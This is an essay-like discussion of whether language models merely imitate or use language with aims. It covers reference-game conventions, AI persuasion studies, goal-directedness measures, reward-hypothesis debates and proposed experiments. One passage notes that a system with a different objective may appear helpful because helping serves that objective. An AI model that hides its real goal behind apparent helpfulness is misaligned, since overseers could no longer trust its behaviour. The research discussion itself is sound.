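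Someone who thinks language models merely imitate can accept that some models plan. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a system that predicts their lines well has to anticipate how those lines will end. These experiments count against the idea that a model picks each word without planning later ones. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" is a plan about words, and it is not evidence that the model wants a reader to believe or do anything.

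### Settling on shorter names

In a reference game, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from several others. When two people play repeatedly with the same pictures, their descriptions get shorter. "The one that looks like a person skating with one leg in the air" might become "the skater" after a few rounds. To do this well, a player has to keep track of what the partner already understands.

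*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found that models which handle both text and images did not make their descriptions more efficient on their own. For *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained such models in simulated games with each other, without collecting more data from people. When the trained models played with human partners, using photographs and figures made of simple shapes, their messages became up to 41 percent shorter over a game and success rose by 15 percent. People also responded faster to them. Training for success alone or for short messages alone was not enough.

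A simple example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a 12-word description works 95 percent of the time, while a two-word name works 50 percent of the time at first and 95 percent once the partner knows it. If the reward is 1 for success minus 0.02 for each word, the average rewards are:

| | Long description | Short name |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| After the partner knows the name | 0.71 | 0.91 |

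The best policy is to start with the long description and switch to the name later. The speaker would have no reason to switch if only success counted, and it would do best to say nothing if only length counted. The reward in this example is a single number calculated by a fixed rule, but the words that maximize it change because the listener's knowledge changes.

The models learned this by practising with each other, yet people could still understand them. In the experiments on language drift, agents that practised together often ended up with a code that only they could follow. The penalty for long messages may have led these models to use names that drew on the earlier conversation, which a human partner had also seen.

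The partners of Vaduguru and colleagues' models did better as the messages got shorter, so the models had at least learned which words they could safely leave out. If they had only imitated the human habit of repeating a description with fewer words each time, without regard to whether the partner could still follow, they would probably have become harder to understand. They may have learned what listeners in general can follow, though, rather than keeping track of what each partner knew. Developers can also teach conventions partly through examples. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes training the open models Gemma and Llama first on sample completions and then on preferences between completions.

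### Having an effect and aiming at it

Language models can change people's attitudes and how much they give. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.5. The difference was larger for donations. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points, while the confidence interval for AI was 16.6 to 26.0 points. People also rated AI higher than the canvassers on all seven ways the researchers thought a conversation might encourage giving, including stirring emotions and explaining what a donation would achieve.

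Something can have an effect without aiming at it. A charity could print a thousand different leaflets and keep the one that raises the most money. That leaflet might raise more than a canvasser does, but it has no aim, because the charity made the choice. A speaker aims at an effect if it chooses its words because it expects them to have that effect, and would choose others if it expected those to work better.

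Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot responds to what the other person says, but this does not prove that it has an aim. Records of human persuaders contain replies to objections, and an imitator could reproduce them. Outperforming the canvassers is better evidence of an aim, because a system that copied typical canvassers should do only about as well as they do. But an imitator could still do better by combining the methods of many persuaders and using more facts than any one of them knows. Written dialogue may also suit a machine better than it suits professional persuaders.

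Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure something closer to an aim. They define goal-directedness by a model's willingness to use the abilities it has in pursuit of a goal, because success at a task may say more about ability than about willingness. Suppose a model can find the cheapest of ten steel suppliers 90 percent of the time when that is all we ask. We then tell it to buy steel as cheaply as possible, and it chooses the cheapest supplier only 50 percent of the time. Choosing at random would succeed 10 percent of the time, so one simple score would be

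(50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

By this score, the model uses half of its available ability. Everitt and colleagues compared models' abilities with their performance on four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

A lack of full goal-directedness does not by itself show that the models are only imitating someone who has a goal, because people are not fully goal-directed either. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on not using every available means to an end. A canvasser who refuses to lie, for example, is still speaking for a purpose. A high score would also not show what the goal was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a different objective may appear helpful because helping serves that objective. The paperclip machine would get a high score for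 serving its customers well, although it serves them only to make more paperclips.

Evidence from inside a model could help separate what the model aims to do from the effect its words have. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Internal patterns for "repeat" or "switch" became active before it answered, and when the researchers swapped these patterns, the model's choice reversed. So something like a strategy was causing its answers, but each answer was a single letter and was not meant to influence anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion with real listeners, but measured only the effect on them, not the model's aim.

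If someone found such a strategy behind a persuasive message, a defender of "mere imitation" could still say that the model was playing the part of a persuader, as instructed. This objection is weaker, because an actor who worked out what would convince a householder and really changed her mind would be doing more than reciting a part.

### Learning from conversation

Children learn to talk partly by finding out what their words achieve, whereas a language model first learns from text written by others. BabyLM is a research competition that tests whether small language models can learn from much less data than usual. Its call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), describes two example systems that the organisers planned to provide for entrants who wanted their models to learn by interacting. In one, a model that has already learned from text is trained further by reinforcement learning, with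 feedback on how well it communicates. In the other, the model GPT-2 Small receives incomplete texts over 20 rounds and learns from corrections in ordinary language.

A correction shows the learner what a better speaker would have said, so it is partly another example to imitate. The learner can also find out from feedback on communication whether a message got through, without being given a better one.

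*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a small model on short exchanges from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations between children and their caregivers. It then used several kinds of reinforcement learning to try to make the model, playing the child, more fluent and appropriate in dialogue with a simulated caregiver. The full title adds that "developmentally inspired reinforcement learning" was not enough either.

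This result is evidence against the view that a little conversation is enough to turn a model that imitates language into one that uses it. It doesn't show that language models can't learn from communication, because the model was small and, unlike a child, didn't need anything its caregiver could provide. A child who asks for juice and gets milk has a reason to try another word. The model learned to give replies that suited the conversation, but rewarding such replies can teach a model to sound more like a child in conversation without giving it a reason to communicate.

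A defender of the "mere imitation" view could also dismiss a positive result on similar grounds, arguing that the model might only have learned which replies score well. That objection would be fair if the score came from comparing the model's replies with a child's. It would be too hasty if the score depended on whether a listener had understood, because people also learn which words work by seeing how others react.

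Models can also learn during a conversation, without further training. The models of Vaduguru and colleagues do this when they start using a shorter name for a picture, because the text from which they choose their next words includes the earlier rounds. Sutton's complaint that language models do not change when something unexpected happens is therefore too strong if it includes their behavior within a conversation. But their parameters stay the same, so a model that starts a new game without a record of the last one has nothing to indicate that its partner would understand "the skater", while a person might remember the name for weeks. This seriously limits what a model can learn by talking to people, but giving it more goals would not remove the limit.

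## Experiments that would decide the question

An experiment can decide between the two sides only if each says beforehand what it expects, because otherwise both can explain away almost any result. If a system trained on one reward turns out to be narrow, a defender of single rewards can say that its world was too simple. If the system turns out to be broad, Deutsch's supporters can say that it still cannot choose what to think about.

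### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Reward can be used to explain any behavior after the fact. If a machine built to make paperclips stopped work to watch a sunset, we could always say that sunsets must be rewarding for it. Roitblat makes this kind of complaint about *Reward is enough* in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calling its thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also thinks it is circular, because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He borrows an example from Noam Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Someone who looks at a painting might say "Dutch", "crooked" or "let's get some lunch". Skinner could not have predicted which, but whatever the person said, he would have to assume that something about the painting had earned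 them a reward for that remark before.

The charge of circularity is too strong, because no definition guarantees that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will learn to talk, and the claim that it will could be false. But the claim is too vague. Silver and colleagues don't say how rich the world has to be or how long the agent needs, so if the agent never talks, they can ask for a richer world or more time.

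MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to check whether a supposed goal explains anything. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. They ask how much better we can predict its moves by assuming that it wants the cheese than by guessing:

score = average log probability of its moves, assuming the goal − average log probability when guessing.

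The first term uses whatever level of skill fits the mouse best. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the two terms are −0.50 and −0.69 (in natural logarithms), and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A reward that the mouse cannot affect scores 0, because it is compatible with every move and so doesn't help predict which one the mouse will make.

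This does not rule out a reward invented afterwards. Any mouse with consistent habits gets a perfect score if the reward is for moving exactly as it did. Researchers therefore have to name the reward before they watch the mouse, then check it in new situations. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is under a more and a less goal-directed way of generating behaviour. One way to do this is to draw rewards that depend on only a few situations, which should make behaviour that needs a tailor-made reward look unlikely.

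### A test that Deutsch would accept

Deutsch denies that a general intelligence has any fixed criterion of success that we could test. To show why, he imagines a school that teaches disobedience and sets an exam in it. If the school gave extra credit for skipping the exam, a pupil who skipped it to earn the credit would be obeying the school. Deutsch expects, as Turing did, that we will recognize an artificial general intelligence when we see one. But people who disagree about what general intelligence is may also disagree about whether a particular system has it.

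David Deutsch has accepted one test. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes his conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would fit gravity into quantum physics. In the wording quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, the model could also tell "its story of how it did it", including why it chose to work on that problem. Asked whether this would show general intelligence, Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes." The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he believes human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. So he and Altman would apparently accept the same evidence,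 a real discovery together with the model's reasons for pursuing it.

Deutsch conceded a lot here, because the test sets no conditions on how OpenAI trained the model. If GPT-8 passed after training on fixed rewards, he would have to give up his claim that programmers must abandon training towards a testable objective. He doesn't expect this to happen, and told The Spectator that existing language models are not the way to achieve general intelligence.

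We would learn very little from a failure, since no human has solved quantum gravity either. A model could also have learned from physicists' memoirs how such stories usually go. To check that its story was true, we would need records of its work showing, for example, that it had considered other problems and dropped them for the reasons it gave.

The closest case so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved a problem about these equations, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have struggled to learn anything from it. One mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026) says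 the AI followed an approach that others had developed over many years. The proof is impressive evidence of ability, but Deutsch's standard requires both a discovery and the story behind it, and this case has little of the story. The problem had been on the prize list since 2000, so finding it took no unusual curiosity.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more practical test. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) describes it as training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The researchers would already know the answer, and the system could not have copied it. But if they told the system what to work on, they would not be testing whether it can choose a problem for itself, which is what Deutsch cares about most.

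### Copies that differ only in their goals

A more direct experiment would train three copies of one agent in the same world for the same number of steps. The first would be rewarded only for making paperclips. The second would have separate rewards for paperclips, safety and the trust of its neighbours, and the third would set its own goals. Researchers would then give all three tasks that none had encountered, such as building a bridge, and measure how quickly they learned and how good they eventually became. Each copy would need a reason to try, so the first could be offered paperclips, while the third might want tools for its own projects.

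The main confound is practice. A copy that sets its own goals will probably try a greater variety of things, and this could help it whoever had chosen them. A fourth copy, the follower, would therefore receive the third copy's goals in the same order, as instructions. The results could then separate the positions:

| Result on new tasks | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The copy that sets its own goals stays ahead of all the others | Evidence for Deutsch and against Silver and colleagues |
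| That copy and the follower do equally well, ahead of the rest | Varied practice helps, but choosing the goals does not |
| The copy with several rewards learns faster, but the copy with one catches up | Vamplew and colleagues are right about speed, but one number does not prevent breadth |
| All four do equally well throughout | Evidence against both Deutsch and Vamplew and colleagues |

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained an agent in small grid worlds on goals that the system found for itself. The agent adapted to unfamiliar tasks better than agents that started from scratch or trained by an earlier method without outside rewards. But the part of the system that looked for goals had a fixed reward, which was higher for goals the agent was likely to miss. A goal the agent reached in three of its last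 ten attempts had a difficulty of 0.7. Pappalardo had also decided what could count as a goal, such as a particular number of each object in the grid. Deutsch would probably say that this agent never chose its own goals, but his supporters would then need to explain how to build one that does.

Choosing its own goals may help an agent only by saving time. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), a language-model agent picked its practice goals from a set in which 80 percent were impossible, so picking at random would have wasted most of its attempts. A second agent given the same goals to practice would save the same time without choosing any.

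Two other studies show how easily such comparisons go wrong. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) trained 13 copies of one kind of learner with a hand-made reward and 13 with each of two built-in drives to explore. The hand-made reward was for the same achievements that most of the exploration measures counted. This suited the study's purpose of showing the best possible performance, but it gave the agents trained on that reward an advantage. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) let each simulated fly make 50 million decisions and changed only its built-in drive. But it trained each version only once, so a difference between two versions could be luck.

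### One reward in richer and richer worlds

The next experiment would keep the reward fixed and vary the training environment. One copy of the paperclip machine would train alone with a single kind of wire. Other copies would train for the same length of time in environments that added, step by step, changing seasons, rival buyers who sometimes lied, and customers who asked questions. All the copies would then attempt the same unfamiliar tasks.

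Silver and colleagues should expect an agent with a single reward to gain a broader range of abilities at each step. It would count against them if that range stopped growing while agents with several rewards, trained in the same worlds, continued to improve. If both kinds of agent stopped improving at the same step, the cause might be a lack of memory. Anyone who thinks that making paperclips is too narrow a goal to produce general intelligence would have to explain any steady growth in the single-reward agent's abilities.

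The same worlds could test Jebari and Lundborg's argument with another series of agents whose only objective is a winning position on a chessboard. The argument predicts that these agents will remain specialists even when the world contains opponents they could bribe. An agent that learned to bargain with its opponents would be evidence against the argument.

The main confound is that a richer world may contain more of the skills in the final test. For example, a machine that has answered customers' questions has already practised conversation. Researchers should therefore choose the test tasks before they build the worlds and keep those tasks out of every world. The reward should also be simple to count. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that improves by practising in unfamiliar virtual worlds, where a reward model based on the language model Gemini scores its attempts. Some of that agent's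 breadth could come from what Gemini learned from people.

DeepMind's XLand agents trained in a great variety of worlds, but what earned the reward also varied between games, so the effects of the two kinds of variety are hard to separate. Varied training can also change an agent's goals as well as its abilities. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained on goals with more kinds of features, such as shapes and colours, went on to pursue more goals. When two training goals shared a feature, their order also mattered. Before attributing the paperclip machine's broad abilities to a single final goal, researchers would have to check that making paperclips was still its only final goal.

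### Learners that have never read anything

To find out whether one reward can produce language, researchers would need learners that had never seen human text. They could reward these learners only for a shared task, such as repairing bridges. Some learners would work only with each other and some with people, for the same number of exchanges. Each learner would then get a new partner, who would bring up a subject that was absent from training, such as an illness. The partner would have to be another learner that knew the group's code for those trained with each other, and a human stranger for those trained with people. Researchers would then measure whether the two could complete a task that required them to understand each other, such as finding the right medicine.

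Silver and colleagues should expect both groups to communicate, and the second to learn a human language because it is useful. If the second group picked up only a few phrases, even after long training in a rich world, that would count against *Reward is enough*. Deutsch should expect a learner that merely repeats what has earned rewards, without guessing at what others mean, to fail on the new topic. If it succeeded, that would count heavily against his view. Vamplew and colleagues could accept that a learner with a single reward would make simple requests, but would expect it to be worse at balancing persuasion and trust than a learner with several rewards.

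The main confound is the knowledge that designers build into an agent. Roitblat recalls a 1986 program that learned the past tenses of English verbs. Critics showed that its designers' representation of the sounds already contained the information it needed. He makes a similar point about AlphaZero, which did not have to learn that players take turns or that it could not pile up the stones. A useful control would be a copy of the agent with the same design but rewarded at random, because anything that copy could do would not be due to the task's reward.

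The language games studied by Kottur and colleagues and by Lowe and colleagues resemble the first group on a tiny scale. Ineffable Intelligence plans to train without human text, which could lead to a much larger version. For the second group, researchers have mostly used substitutes for people.

There may also be a moral reason not to run the largest version. Deutsch considers evolving a general intelligence from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He argues that if this succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering. This objection applies only if the learners might become able to suffer. It is no reason to avoid games with 64 objects, but it would become more serious as the learners became more capable.

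### Changing what a model has stored

The last experiment would test whether a language model's words depend on what it has stored about the world and its listener. Suppose a model is arranging deliveries with a merchant for a warehouse that is shut on Tuesdays. Researchers find every internal pattern that records the closing day and change the day to Thursday. They keep everything else the same, including the merchant's messages. If the model uses this information to choose its words, it should now accept a delivery on Tuesday and refuse one on Thursday.

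Researchers could also change a model's record of what its listener knows. In the picture game, a model that had begun to call a figure "the skater" should return to a full description if researchers marked the name as unknown to its partner.

The main confound is that the change might only make a particular word more likely. A model that suddenly says "Thursday" more often has not necessarily changed its view of when the warehouse is shut. A better test would avoid the word altogether. If it is Wednesday and the merchant offers to come tomorrow, the altered model should ask for another day. Researchers could also include conversations that the closing day should not affect and use the score

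share of relevant replies that change correctly − share of irrelevant replies that change.

A model that changed 90 percent of the relevant replies correctly and 5 percent of the irrelevant ones would score 0.85. If it changed 80 percent of the irrelevant replies instead, it would score 0.1. Changing an unrelated record by the same amount would show how much any interference disrupts the replies.

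A high score would count against the view that language models only choose likely words without regard to facts or listeners. If the researchers had found the right record, a low score would count against Cappelen and Dever's view that the models are complete linguistic agents. The researchers should also test a base model. If it did as well as a model with further training, next-token prediction alone would have been enough to produce that score.

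Gurnee and colleagues have already done a similar experiment for facts. When they swapped a model's record of which language it was reading, only some of its words changed. That experiment did not involve what a listener knew.

### What depends on definitions

Suppose the paperclip machine did well in all these experiments, learning every new task, talking to strangers about anything and adjusting its words to what they knew. It would still not be a general intelligence by Deutsch's definition. If his supporters expected no difference between what it and a general intelligence could do, more tests would not help, because the disagreement would be about what "intelligence" means.

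That disagreement already affects how people interpret existing systems. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises a commentary in *Nature* arguing that language models are general intelligences because of the breadth and depth of their abilities. He objects that the commentary equates intelligent behaviour with intelligence, and that developers build models to pass the same tests that others then use to judge them. Testing models on tasks hidden from their developers could answer the second objection, but no score can answer the first, because scores only measure behaviour.

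The older reward hypothesis has the same problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether it is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes". One example is goals with incomparable values, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists among those that rewards can't express. An experiment could show that people sometimes refuse to rank justice against mercy, but someone would still have to decide whether the refusal is part of their goal or a failure to work out what their goal is.

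"Use" is just as hard to settle. The experiment with altered records could show that a model chooses its words according to what a listener knows. This might satisfy someone who defines language use by how a speaker selects words, but not an enactivist who thinks it requires a living body. Someone who calls the model's language "mere imitation" could also say that a perfect imitator of an informed speaker would need the same records. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) leaves for future work the related question of whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. Researchers can look inside a model for particular processes, but they first have to agree on which processes count. They don't need that agreement to test whether the machine will understand a merchant's next message.
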